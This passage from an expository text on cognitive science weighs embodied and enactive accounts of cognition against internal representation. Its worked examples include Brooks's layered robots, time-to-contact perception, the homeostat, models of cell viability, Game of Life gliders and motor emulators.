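1. The avoiding layer treats each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, and the force weakens with the square of the distance. A wall one metre to the left pushes with strength 1, a wall two metres to the right pushes back with strength 0.25, and the robot moves right. Another reflex stops it if something is directly in front.
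2. The wandering layer picks a random direction about every ten seconds and adds it to these forces.
3. The exploring layer looks for distant places and steers towards them, overriding the random direction while leaving the avoidance in place.

The lower layers keep working when engineers add a new one. The robot Allen could cross a cluttered room towards a far corner. Its route resulted from the directions the layers produced and the positions of the furniture, though an observer might think Allen had planned it. Two smaller robots, Tom and Jerry, chased moving objects and kept a short distance from them, and their three-layer program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates.

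In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described the layers as producing activity in parallel, interacting directly with the world and very little with one another. Critics took the title literally, and Jordanous (2020) recounts in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* that Brooks later called their criticism invalid. Brooks had rejected the complete symbolic models of traditional artificial intelligence and any explicit representation of goals, but allowed partial models of the world.

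Even Allen is a debatable example of a robot without representations. Brooks himself wrote that each sonar return "represented a repulsive force". The exploring layer also tracked how far the robot had travelled, because the avoiding layer kept pushing it off course. The robot used this record to correct its heading, and the record stood in for something its sensors couldn't currently detect, so it seems to meet the definition of a representation given earlier. The layers are also networks of finite-state machines, which are as digital as Shakey's programs.

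Brooks defended the larger programme with an argument from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks concluded that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning and language are fairly simple once an animal can move and sense. He admitted that the dates also fit the opposite reading, in which symbols were the decisive invention and progress sped up once they existed. He replied that robots built on symbols performed worse than his. This was a fair point about mobile robots in 1990, but it is little evidence about reasoning.

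### What a moving animal can see

Brooks's slogan presupposes that the surroundings offer enough information to act on. The American psychologist James Gibson had argued for this since the 1960s, in what he called ecological psychology. The usual view is that the eye receives too little information, because any pattern of light on the retina could have come from infinitely many arrangements of surfaces, so the brain has to infer the right one from background knowledge. Ecological psychologists reply that this is true of a still image but not of a moving animal. As the animal moves, the pattern of light changes in regular ways, and certain features of the changing pattern depend only on the surroundings.

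An animal can brake in time to avoid a collision without working out the object's size, distance or speed, if it responds to the ratio between the angle the object takes up in its field of view and the rate at which that angle grows. An object of width w, at distance d, approaching at speed v, takes up an angle of about w/d, which grows at the rate wv/d². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives d/v, the time left before impact. A car two metres wide, 40 metres away and approaching at 20 metres per second takes up 0.05 radians, and this grows by 0.025 radians per second, so the ratio is two seconds. A truck twice as wide, twice as far away and twice as fast produces the same angle and growth rate, and would also arrive in two seconds.

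Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances, the opportunities for action that their surroundings offer. A knee-high ledge offers an adult a place to sit and a toddler something to climb, so an affordance depends on both the surface and the body.

The philosopher Anthony Chemero combined these ideas with dynamics in what he calls radical embodied cognitive science. In the general equations for an agent and its surroundings, a function s gives the effect of the surroundings on the agent's senses, but the mathematics of dynamics does not specify what s should contain. Gibson's psychology specifies quantities like the ratio above, which already bear on what the animal can do. If such quantities are available whenever the animal needs them, there is less reason to think it stores a model of the scene.

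The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this argument. An organism is in constant contact with sunlight, humidity and the moon's gravity, but only some of these affect its behaviour. One natural way to describe the difference is that the organism detects and represents only some of these features. Whether detection counts as representation depends on one's theory of representation. On the definition used here, it does only if some state stands in for the feature and the organism uses that state as a stand-in.

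### Steering and catching

According to Riley and Holden, the psychologist William Warren models a moving animal's goals as attractors and its obstacles as repellers. A simple law of this kind shows how a route can arise without a planned path. Let φ be the direction in which someone is walking and ψ the direction of the goal as they see it:

d²φ/dt² = −b dφ/dt − k(φ − ψ)

The first term damps the turning, and the second turns the walker towards the goal, more strongly the further off course they are. With b = 3 and k = 2, a walker who is 20 degrees off a distant goal is 12 degrees off after one second and about 2 degrees off after three.

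An obstacle adds a term that pushes the heading away from the obstacle's direction and fades as the angle between them grows. Suppose a post stands exactly in line with the goal. While the post is far away, its push is weak and walking straight ahead is stable. As the walker approaches, the push grows. When it exceeds the pull of the goal, the straight heading becomes unstable and two new attractors appear, one on each side. This change is a bifurcation, and its parameter is the walker's distance from the post. If the push is twice the pull for small angles and fades by about 7% per degree, the two new headings are about 10 degrees to the left and right. A slight lean to the left or right then determines which side the walker passes on.

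Catching a fly ball seems much more likely to require prediction. A fielder could estimate the ball's speed and angle as it leaves the bat, use an internal model of how balls fly to calculate where it will land, and run there.

The other solution uses the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. The tangent of that angle is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. Suppose a ball is hit at 15 metres per second horizontally and 20 metres per second upwards. Ignoring air resistance, it lands 61 metres away after about four seconds. For a fielder already standing there, the tangent is 0.33 after one second, 0.65 after two and 0.98 after three, so it rises at a steady rate. For a fielder ten metres too far back, the values are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.61, so the rise slows down. For one ten metres too far forward, they are 0.42, 0.96 and 2.6, so the rise speeds up.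 The control law is therefore to run forward when the rise slows down, run back when it speeds up, and otherwise keep going as before. Psychologists call this optical acceleration cancellation.

Suppose the fielder keeps the tangent rising steadily until the ball comes down to eye level. The height is then zero, but the tangent is still above zero. Since the tangent is height divided by distance, the distance must also be zero, which means the ball has reached the fielder. This argument doesn't depend on the physics of the ball, so it holds in wind as well as in still air, and the fielder never needs to know where the ball will land.

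Successful catches can't show which method people use, because both lead to the ball. If the ball's path changes after it has left the bat, a fielder who follows the control law speeds up or slows down as the view changes, while a fielder who predicts keeps running to the old landing place until they make a new prediction. But a fielder who made a fresh prediction many times a second would run in nearly the same way as one who followed the law, so this test gives the clearest evidence against a single early prediction. The law also can't explain how a fielder who looks away from the ball still gets to the right place, which is a small case of the general problem of acting on things that are absent.

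### Searching when there is no signal

Steering and catching both start with something to see, but an animal looking for food often has no cues to follow. Fedosov, Yakimenko and Stepanov (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence*, asked how simple a circuit could be and still search an empty area, then stay near food once it found some.

Their simulated agent moves on a flat surface and drives a left and a right motor. Each of its units counts signals over a fixed time window. When a unit detects nothing, it sends pulses quickly, and more to the right motor than the left, so the agent curves. When it detects food, it sends pulses more slowly and the turn reverses. The first unit has a window of 0.15 seconds. The others have windows of several seconds and are wired crosswise, so each partly opposes the first unit's turn.

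In an empty area, the first unit starts the agent turning in a tight circle. The second unit widens the turn after three seconds and the third widens it further after six, so the agent spirals outwards. When the agent meets food, the first unit reacts almost at once while the slower two continue the old turn. As they catch up, the agent settles into weaving along the food. No unit learns, and none selects between searching and feeding.

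Fedosov and colleagues tested 63 configurations, with 1,000 trials of each. To find out what the spiral required, they scored paths from 0 to 1 by how steadily they moved outwards while turning the same way:

| Circuit | Score |
|---|---|
| Three units, different windows, crossed wiring | 0.395 |
| Three units, same window, crossed wiring | 0.073 |
| Three units, different windows, no crossed wiring | 0.088 |
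| Two units, different windows, crossed wiring | 0.127 |
| One unit | 0.067 |

Both the different windows and the crossed wiring were necessary, and two units were too few. A four-unit circuit collected about three times as much food from a band as a single unit did (284 items against 88). When Fedosov and colleagues increased the number of units from three to seven, though, the spirals became more regular but the agents ate less (530 items instead of 749), because the slowest units delayed the change from searching to feeding.

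The claim that the behaviour is robust is weaker. After random changes of up to 30% in the lengths of the windows, the score fell to 0.091. Fedosov and colleagues count this as a surviving spiral because it is above 0.05, but in their test of necessary conditions they required 0.20 and counted a circuit that scored 0.088 as a failure. The three-unit circuit scored only 0.165 in a separate set of shorter runs. All these results come from simulations with a signal that is either on or off, and the study doesn't show that any animal has such a circuit.

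It does show that switching between two kinds of behaviour need not involve a part that decides when to switch. A sceptic could describe the six-second count as a crude memory of whether there has been food lately. Whether such a mechanism counts as memory is also a question for the simulated agents that Beer evolved and analysed, where there is much more detail to argue over.

### Who did the work?

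An obvious objection is that all these examples still depend on intelligent calculation, done earlier and somewhere else. Somebody chose the lengths of the legs and the time windows. McGeer found that walking was possible across a wide range of designs, but that the front-to-back position of the legs' mass had to be right within narrow limits, and that a little friction at the hip could destroy the gait. Collins and colleagues tried various foot shapes for the Cornell robot, and only one worked. In an animal, evolution would have done this fitting.

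The objection is right that the walker doesn't explain its own design, and that an account of why animals walk well needs evolution as well as mechanics. But if this counted against the embodied case, it would also show that brains do nothing, since evolution shaped them too. The length of an animal's leg helps produce each step, however the leg came to have that length. A good design also doesn't have to come from calculation, because natural selection keeps the legs that work without representing why they do.

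The objection is stronger as a point about flexibility. A design made in advance can only fit conditions that are stable enough to design for. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, list the use of bodily and physical constraints among the main principles of biological intelligence, but they also argue that organisms need abilities their genes can't fully specify in advance. Their example is a tadpole whose eyes experimenters have moved to its tail. The eyes connect to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpole can still learn from what it sees. No ancestor had a body like that, so selection can't have fitted the body to the task the way McGeer fitted his walker's legs to the ramp.

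A well-built body can leave a robot much less to learn, as the MIT biped shows. Its body could already walk down a ramp. On level ground it made small random changes to the 35 numbers in its controller at each step and used the effect on its walking to improve them. It typically learned to walk in about ten minutes, or 600 steps, with no simulation beforehand. According to Collins and colleagues, earlier attempts to make two-legged robots learn had needed either a prohibitive number of simulated trials or ready-made movements.

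Slow nerves also limit how far an agent can rely on constant contact with the world. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) think that a body is probably necessary for general intelligence. They also point out that any agent with a body has delays between sensing and moving, and that effective agents use prediction to deal with them. They expect that such agents may develop internal models of themselves and their surroundings for planning. One can therefore accept nearly everything in the embodied case and still think that brains represent and compute. The walkers and layered robots show only that a controller need not contain a full description of whatever the agent does well.

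The Cornell biped's designers also supplied its purpose. A fall is a failure because they wanted the robot to walk, and nothing in its equations makes it one, just as with the miswired calculator. A tadpole that stops swimming towards food, however, will die whatever anyone wants from it.

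## The enactive case: living agents and where their goals come from

An equation of motion specifies what a system will do next but, as with the miswired calculator, not whether the system has gone wrong. A biologist may well say that a bacterium swimming away from sugar has failed at something, but nobody would say this of a planet, whatever path it took. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) use this contrast in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* to set out the problem of norms, which is to explain what makes a natural system's behaviour good or bad when no designer has decided this.

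One evolutionary answer, from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, is that a heart ought to pump because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. Barandiaran and Egbert describe a rival view, in which selection favoured the heart because pumping already benefited the animals that had one. The eyes on the tadpole's tail can work well or badly for it even though selection never favoured them. Enactivism, the view that cognition is the activity by which a self-maintaining living agent makes sense of its surroundings, therefore looks for norms in the organism's present organisation. A living thing must maintain itself, so whatever threatens that is bad for it.

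### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby gave an early mathematical form to part of this idea. He used the term "essential variables" for the quantities, such as temperature, that an animal must keep within limits. These limits mark out a region of state space, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the animal's path inside that region.

In the late 1940s Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show how a system could find such behaviour without any knowledge of its situation. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position affected the other three through electric currents. The magnets' positions were the essential variables. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit stepped to another of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had drawn at random. This changed how the unit responded to the others. If the new setting also proved unstable, the switch stepped again. Once the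 units happened on a stable combination of settings, the magnets returned to the centre and the switches stopped.

A single variable is enough to show the principle. Let x be a magnet's distance from the centre, with dx/dt = ax, and let the machine draw a new value of a whenever x lies outside the range from −1 to 1. With a = 0.5, a disturbance of 0.1 grows to 1 in about 4.6 units of time. If the next draw is 0.8, x keeps growing and the machine draws again. If that draw is −0.7, x shrinks back into range and the machine keeps the value. A fast process changes x and a slow one changes the parameter a, and the slow process stops only when x is back in range.

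Random search works badly when many parts must be right at the same time. If ten units each have an even chance of a good setting and all ten must be good in the same draw, the machine needs 1,024 draws on average. If each unit can keep a good setting while the others are redrawn, the average falls below five.

The homeostat leaves the problem of norms unsolved because Ashby chose its limits. Its magnets are not harmed when they reach the end of their range, so it succeeds or fails only by his standard.

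### Self-production and sense-making

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as systems that need no outside builder. A cell's chemistry makes the enzymes and membrane it needs to keep going. They called this organisation autopoiesis, or self-production. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), which argues that cognition is not fundamentally computation, explains that this organisation is circular because every component process depends on at least one other process in the system and helps to produce at least one other. A candle flame or a hurricane also keeps going by using energy from its surroundings, but neither makes its own working parts.

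On this view, the most basic norm comes with self-production, "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". The philosopher Hans Jonas had made the underlying point in the 1960s that an organism, unlike a stone, exists only as long as it keeps doing something.

Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch brought the idea into cognitive science in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, they defined cognition as the "bringing forth" of domains of significance through an organism's activity, which its past dealings with its environment have shaped. Enactivists call this sense-making. Sugar has a chemical structure whether or not anything is alive, but it is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it. Water, likewise, is a thick syrup to a paramecium, which has to drill through it, and a thin fluid to a porpoise. (Daniel Hutto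 and Erik Myin, who also call themselves enactivists, deny that such basic cognition has any content that could be true or false.)

### Dying by degrees

Under autopoiesis alone, a cell either produces itself or doesn't, so a sick cell that can recover counts the same as a healthy one. The enactive theorist Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity in 2005. An adaptive organism distinguishes changes that move it towards the limits of its viability from changes that move it away, and acts to turn the first kind into the second. Barandiaran and Egbert found this hard to measure because it doesn't specify how close to the limits an organism must be before it acts. They built a model in which the chemistry determines the limits.

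Let A be the amount of self-producing material in a very simple cell and F the concentration of food. With Barandiaran and Egbert's constants filled in,

dA/dt = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A

The first term is the rate at which A turns food into more A. The second is the same reaction running backwards, and the third is decay. When F is 1.4, A has resting points at 0, 1.76 and 7.57. The dead state at 0 and the living state at 7.57 are attractors, and the point at 1.76 is unstable. This is the same bistable pattern as the flipped switch. If F falls below about 1.1, the living state disappears in a bifurcation and only the dead one remains.

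Suppose a cell is resting at A = 7.57 when the food drops from 1.4 to 1.0. A starts falling towards zero and passes 1.76 after about 5.3 units of time. If the food returns to 1.4 before then, the cell recovers. After that, 1.4 is too little, but raising the food to 2.0 would still save the cell until about 6.4 units.

Barandiaran and Egbert call a state precarious if the cell is still alive but will die unless its surroundings change. Each precarious state has a smallest steady increase in food that would save the cell. They call the pattern of these required increases the normative field. It gives the norm a size as well as a direction, because the required increase grows as A falls.

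They then let the cell move. It runs straight ahead while food is increasing and tumbles to a random new direction when food is decreasing, with some error in its sensing. One simulated cell started in a precarious state, moved towards the food, wandered off, turned back and survived. Another started too far out and died while moving the right way. In this model, a cell can therefore act in line with its norm and still die, or make mistakes and survive.

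The normative field consists of facts about what would happen under other conditions. It doesn't push the cell, so the equations need no extra force to account for it. But the cell in this model also doesn't sense its own condition. More food is always better for it, so it can steer by food alone, without using A. Barandiaran and Egbert think that full agency may require the processes that set a norm to influence the behaviour that conforms to it, and they point to species of bacteria whose movement depends on their metabolism.

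A harder problem is that an equation of much the same shape could describe a forest fire, with A as the burning area and F as the supply of dry wood. A fire can be past saving too, but few people think that rain is bad for it in the way that starvation is bad for a bacterium. So the norm can't come from the shape of the equation. An enactivist has to rely on the claim that a cell makes itself and a fire doesn't, and Barandiaran and Egbert accept that their single reaction is not enough to make an individual. Even adding autopoiesis shows only that the cell needs food if it is to go on. This is still an advance on the homeostat, because the condition is the cell's own existence rather than an engineer's preference.

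### A glider's limits

The Game of Life, a toy example, shows how limits can arise without anyone imposing them. It is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, an "on" cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an "off" cell turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. The rule applies only to individual cells, so a glider exists only as long as the cells keep re-forming it.

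Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, used the glider to separate three kinds of fragility, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic. The kinds differ in which aspects of a system its definition guarantees and which emerge, and so fall apart without upkeep. The distinction is useful because models of life nearly always guarantee some aspect of the system. Barandiaran and Egbert's cell, for example, can run out of A but cannot lose a membrane, because the model doesn't include one.

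Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, then worked out exactly when a glider survives. They traced how the changes in each of its cells make the next changes possible, which gave them a network of 352 local processes with 5,912 dependencies. From this network they derived every arrangement of the glider and its surroundings, in a patch of 78 cells, that leaves a glider there at the next step. A glider in an otherwise empty grid goes on forever, but only about one in 800 of the arrangements that contain a glider leaves one there at the next step, because most have crowded surroundings.

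Nobody set these limits by hand, but an observer had to decide what counts as the same glider. Beer and colleagues treat any disruption of the pattern as its end. If they had counted a glider that re-forms immediately as having survived, the limits would have been different.

The result also bears on Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity. The glider's viability limits depend partly on an outer ring of cells that can't yet affect it, so it can't detect them. Organisms may be similarly unable to detect their own limits. Beer and colleagues cite earlier models in which an agent stays viable by responding to a stand-in for its essential variables, though this may be more fragile. For instance, a bacterium that follows sugar does well as long as sugar is linked to survival.

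### Perceiving by moving

Enactivists have also applied dynamics to perception through sensorimotor contingencies, which are regularities in how sensations change with movement. For example, the image of a horizontal line on your retina curves when you look at a point above the line, but not when you move your eyes along it. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued in 2001 that seeing is the skilled use of such regularities.

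Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies*, found that people used the term for several different things. They wrote coupled equations for an agent's surroundings, body, senses, internal state and motor commands, and defined four kinds:

1. The sensorimotor environment is how sensations would change with any movement at all. To find it, one deletes the equation by which the internal state drives the motor commands, and varies the commands freely.
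2. The sensorimotor habitat is the set of paths the agent actually takes once that equation is back in place.
3. A sensorimotor coordination is a reliable pattern among those paths that contributes to a task.
4. A sensorimotor strategy is an organisation of such patterns according to a norm, such as efficiency.

In *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, Pak (2023) gives the example of a baby whose arm is tied by a ribbon to a hanging mobile. Physics fixes how far any pull moves the mobile, and this relation belongs to the sensorimotor environment. The rhythm of pulling the baby settles into belongs to the habitat.

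Some regularities exist only in the closed loop. In an experiment that Buhrmann and colleagues describe, people wore a single light sensor on one hand and felt a vibration when it detected light. They could judge how far away a lamp was only by sweeping the arm in an arc that kept the sensor pointing at the lamp, because no single arm position reveals the distance.

The first two definitions need only equations, but the third and fourth refer to tasks and norms, so this theory of perception also needs an account of norms. The baby's game is hard to explain with an account of norms based on staying alive, because the baby's survival doesn't depend on the mobile.

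### Are survival norms too thin?

This gap is much wider for human goals. Playing chess well doesn't make someone better at staying alive, and a hunger striker knowingly acts against survival, the norm that is supposed to be basic. If all norms came from metabolism, the hunger striker would just be malfunctioning.

One enactive reply is that other processes besides metabolism sustain themselves. In other work, Barandiaran looks for norms in patterns of brain activity and behaviour, such as habits, which have their own conditions for continuing. For a habit of running in the evening, A in the cell's equation could stand for the habit's strength and F for the opportunities to run. Each run makes the next more likely, disuse weakens the habit, and below a certain strength it dies out. A week of rain can then be bad for the habit without being bad for the runner's body.

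This reply shows how there could be norms besides survival, but it allows too many. Smoking is also a self-sustaining habit, and a shortage of cigarettes is bad for that habit. A smoker who wants to stop needs a reason to favour one pattern over another, and the fact that both sustain themselves doesn't provide one.

The other reply is about social norms. Barandiaran and Egbert mention an argument, associated with the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, that lying is wrong because truthfulness makes communication possible. If everyone lied all the time, nobody could communicate. This argument has the same form as the one about the cell, with a shared practice in place of the organism. It explains why a community that talks must have some norm of honesty. It is weaker as a reason for one person not to tell one lie, because communication would easily survive it.

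Barandiaran and Egbert set ethical norms aside and argue that explaining simple cases is a sensible first step towards explaining complex ones. That seems right, but nobody has yet produced a model of human norms comparable to the model of the cell.

### Do living things outgrow their equations?

Some theorists who share the enactive picture of life think it undermines the dynamical view. To write an equation of motion, one first has to list the quantities that can change. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that nobody could ever complete this list for evolving life.

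Their main example is the swim bladder, the air-filled sac that keeps a fish from sinking or rising. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish, after water got into some of them and the mixture of air and water took on this new use. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside them, which had not been possible before. Longo and colleagues ask whether anyone could list all the new uses that evolution might find for parts of the human body in the next three million years. They think not, because the possible uses of a part don't form a definite set and there is no order in which to go through them. So the quantities relevant to evolution are unknown in advance, and no equation of motion can include them.

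They also answer the counterexample that physicists can handle systems whose number of variables changes, such as a gas that gains and loses particles. Every new particle in the gas is of a known kind, so only their number is unknown, whereas a swim bladder was a new kind of thing when it evolved.

Longo and colleagues say the argument leaves room for a physical explanation of the heart once hearts have evolved. The same seems to apply to a fielder running to catch a ball, since the fielder already has eyes and legs and nothing new evolves during the ball's four-second flight.

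An endless supply of novelty probably doesn't rule out a fixed law either. The Game of Life has a rule that fits in one sentence, yet mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Beer and colleagues found that the cells that matter to a glider's survival change from one step to the next and include cells outside it, even though the grid and its rule stay the same. So a system's relevant variables can keep changing under a fixed rule.

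Longo and colleagues could reply that the rule for the grid has no term for gliders, just as physics has no term for buoyancy organs, and that mutations can depend on random quantum events. The second point is weak, because a law can give probabilities. The first is good, but it counts against the modelling claim rather than the physical one, because it means that no single model in biological terms could cover the whole history of life.

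*Naturalizing relevance realization* applies the argument to individual organisms. Before an animal can solve a problem, something must determine which of the countless features around it matter. An algorithm that searches for the relevant features first needs a definite set to search, and choosing that set is another problem of the same kind. The paper concludes that organisms can't identify what is relevant by computation alone, and that a simulation can only approximate an organism.

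The regress is a real difficulty for a machine like Shakey, which had to build a model of the room before acting, but less of one for an animal that never searches. A driver who brakes by the ratio of an object's visual angle to its rate of growth does not first choose that ratio from a list. The paper counts a bacterium's response to sugar as a basic case of picking out what is relevant, and attributes it to evolved automatic responses with very little flexibility. Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell does something very similar with a few lines of rules. So the argument needs a further premise, that flexible animals do something no fixed set of responses could. The paper supports this premise mainly with an analogy to Gödel's theorems and a conjecture by the biologist Robert Rosen, rather than with any behaviour that models have failed to reproduce.

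A dynamicist can accept a modest version of the point. Buhrmann and colleagues say their equations hold only within a timeframe. Equations can include some changes, such as learning, as slower rules that alter the faster ones, as in the homeostat. It is harder to include variables that don't exist yet, such as those that appear when a child acquires a new perceptual skill. The dynamical view would then explain a life in stretches, some of which need new equations. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) find a tension between enactivism and the free energy principle, which holds that organisms persist by minimising a measure of surprise. Similar worries about fixed descriptions lie behind that tension.

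### Work, heat and goals

Physics might offer something easier to measure than self-production. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, starts from Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Fagan extends the principle from heat to other conserved quantities and defines intelligence as an efficiency, the goal-directed work an agent brings about divided by the information it irreversibly processes. The definition is the same for a brain and a computer chip.

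The measure of work includes effects that an agent sets off as well as those it powers. Suppose someone spends 10 joules opening a sluice gate, and the stored energy in the surroundings then falls by 1,000 joules. Fagan compares this with what would have happened if the person had done nothing. The person gets credit for 1,010 joules if the water would have stayed where it was, but only 10 if the gate was about to burst anyway with the same result.

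Physics determines these totals, but not which part of them serves a goal. Fagan therefore adds a mathematical operation that selects the part of the work relevant to a chosen purpose. The released water may all count if the purpose was to irrigate a field, but none of it counts if the purpose was to keep the field dry, although the energy and heat are the same in both cases. So the theory measures how efficiently a system pursues a goal that someone has already specified, and does not derive goals from dissipation.

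Dissipation is also too common to distinguish agents from other systems. Chemists can make oil droplets that propel themselves, follow chemical gradients and avoid obstacles. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, compared such droplets with organisms and concluded that neither their organisation nor their behaviour has the essential features of cognition. A bacterium follows a gradient by sensing chemicals, comparing present with past concentrations and switching between ways of moving, and this serves its needs as an organism that can starve. A droplet may follow much the same path without having such needs.

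The two approaches could be combined, with viability supplying the goal that Fagan's formula requires. For Barandiaran and Egbert's cell, the relevant work would be whatever raises the food supply enough to bring the cell out of a precarious state, and one could then ask how much information the cell has to process to do it. But the hunger striker is as much of a problem for the combination as for the enactive account alone, because the strike would count as a failure under the formula, however well it achieved what the striker wanted.

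## The case for internal representation

A hunger striker may refuse food for weeks in order to change a law. The new law can't affect the striker's senses, because it doesn't exist yet and may never exist. When someone walks around a post, by contrast, the post is there and affects what they see throughout. Many philosophers think that explanations that leave out representation stop working somewhere between these two cases.

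Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, gave the argument its standard form. They accepted that devices such as the governor and Brooks's robots can manage without representations, but objected that all of these devices deal with things that send them a usable signal. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if its target sends no such signal. The target may be absent, like tomorrow's coffee, or its signals may be too varied to rely on. The Pope's ring, robes and staff, for example, look nothing alike, yet people can think about the Pope's belongings as a group.

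Their main example comes from macaques. Support from a high-ranking female often decides a fight, and she tends to support the monkeys who groom her. Other macaques often avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming her, and they go on avoiding it long after the grooming has stopped. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some behaviour concerns a target that is absent or sends only unruly signals. Here the grooming is over, and the fight in which the female would step in hasn't happened.
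2. Such a target can't guide the behaviour directly.
3. The agent still behaves appropriately, so it must have the information from somewhere.
4. The source seems to be something inside the agent that stands in for the target.

Clark and Toribio allowed that someone might find an unexpected explanation that does without representations. They argued that nobody had yet done so, and that success with governors and robot insects doesn't justify a general conclusion about minds. A good enough model could meet their challenge, and dynamicists have since built models of memory, imagined action and language with that aim.

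### When one thing stands in for another

Clark and Toribio adopted the philosopher John Haugeland's account of representation, which sets three conditions. A representational system coordinates its behaviour with something that isn't reliably present. It does this by using something else as a stand-in. The stand-in belongs to a general scheme in which other states of the same kind would stand for other things.

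Watt's governor fails the first condition for internal representation, since the engine is always turning its spindle. Brooks's robot Allen comes closer, because it kept a record of how far it had travelled, and different records would have stood for different distances.

Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, points out that Haugeland's definition is circular because it refers to a "representational" scheme. Describing the scheme without that word, as above, removes the circularity but leaves "standing in" unexplained. Emulators and maps are two attempts to make that idea more definite.

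### Predicting the body

The philosopher Rick Grush argued in 2004 that the brain contains emulators, which are internal models of how the body responds to commands. An emulator receives a copy of each command sent to the muscles and predicts the resulting sensations. The prediction is useful because nerves carry signals slowly, so the real sensations arrive later.

Suppose a hand is 10 cm from a cup and reports of its position take 0.1 seconds to reach the brain. Let x be the distance to the cup, and suppose the brain sets the hand's speed at 20 times the last reported distance per second:

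dx/dt = −20 x(t − 0.1)

For the first tenth of a second the brain uses the old report of 10 cm, so the hand moves at two metres per second and ends up 10 cm beyond the cup. It continues to 15 cm beyond, then swings back to about 21 cm on the near side, and each swing after that is wider. A controller of this kind settles only if the multiplier times the delay is less than π/2, or about 1.57, and here it is 2.

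An emulator adds up the movements that the brain has commanded since the last report:

estimated distance now = last reported distance + movement commanded since then

If the brain uses this estimate instead of the late report, the hand is 1.4 cm from the cup after a tenth of a second and 0.2 cm away after two tenths, and it never overshoots. The estimate stands in for the hand's present position, which the senses can't yet report. The estimate can be wrong, for example when a heavy object makes the hand move less than the brain commanded, and the next report then reveals the mismatch. Schlosser's *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency* describes theories of motor control in which the brain uses such comparisons to adjust movements.

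Grush also proposed that the brain can run an emulator without moving the body, which would explain how people imagine moving. An emulator follows an equation of motion, so a dynamicist can include one in a model. It is a problem only for the no-extras claim, because the natural way to explain why the reach succeeds is to say that one quantity is an estimate of another. (Whether every successful agent needs such a model is a separate, mathematical question.)

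### Maps in the head

A paper map represents a country because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. Many philosophers now think that some brain states represent in the same way, and they call these structural representations. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, give four conditions for one:

1. Relations among its parts match relations among the parts of the target, closely enough for the task.
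2. That match helps to guide what the agent does.
3. The agent can use it when the target isn't acting on the agent.
4. The agent can detect when it fails to match the target.

The standard example for defenders of internal representation is a rat navigating. Cells in its hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, fire when the rat is in particular places. The firing rates and the strengths of the connections between the cells correspond to distances between places. Rats appear to plan routes with this "cognitive map" and revise it after mistakes.

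An internal map can explain how a rat succeeds on a route it has never taken. Suppose a rat has always reached food by running three metres east from its nest and then four metres north. If its internal state preserves the distances and directions between nest, corner and food, that state also determines that the food is five metres from the nest in a straight line, 53 degrees north of east. A habit of turning left at the corner contains no information about this direct route.

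Lee and Calder's conditions also exclude the governor. Its arms meet the first two, but they can't stay raised after the engine stops, and no part of the device detects a mismatch between their angle and the engine's speed. Artiga (2024) notes that philosophers use structural representations to oppose more liberal views, which count even the firing of a light-sensitive cell as a representation.

Some critics think it is confused to say that a neural state literally represents anything. Lee and Calder can reply that people call a heart a pump because it moves fluid as manufactured pumps do, and by the same reasoning a brain state that works like a map is a map. This seems to answer the charge of confusion well, but it is less effective against Hutto and Myin, the enactivists who deny that basic cognition has content. Rolla, in *Do babies represent?*, explains their argument that one thing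 can vary with another, as tree rings do with age, without being true or false of it. Detecting a mismatch does give the rat a kind of error, but one could describe this as failing to reach food, without saying that anything in the rat was false.

Lee and Calder claim only that some cognition is representational. They allow that a bacterium may represent nothing, while a person reasoning about what might have happened uses representations. One can therefore accept that passive walkers and a fielder who follows the ball by eye do without representations, and still think that some other behaviour depends on internal maps.

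### Plans

Schlosser argues that long-term planning is another representation-hungry phenomenon, and that it can't be reduced to thinking about absent or unruly things. He thinks planning would remain hard to explain without representations even if dynamicists could explain those other cases. On the usual view, planning involves belief-like states, which represent how the world is, and desire-like states, which represent how it is to be.

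Someone who decides in January to run a marathon in October might get up at six on a wet March morning to train, while a neighbour with the same shoes and the same road stays in bed. Their surroundings are the same, so the difference must lie in the people. If the organisers move the race to November, the runner shifts the whole schedule at once. A state that represents the date of the race would explain this, whereas a set of habits, each tied to its own situation, would have to change one by one.

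A training calendar on the fridge could hold the dates, but the runner consults it only because they intend to race. The enactivist also cannot treat the plan as a self-sustaining habit from the start, since a person cannot already have a habit of doing something they have never done.

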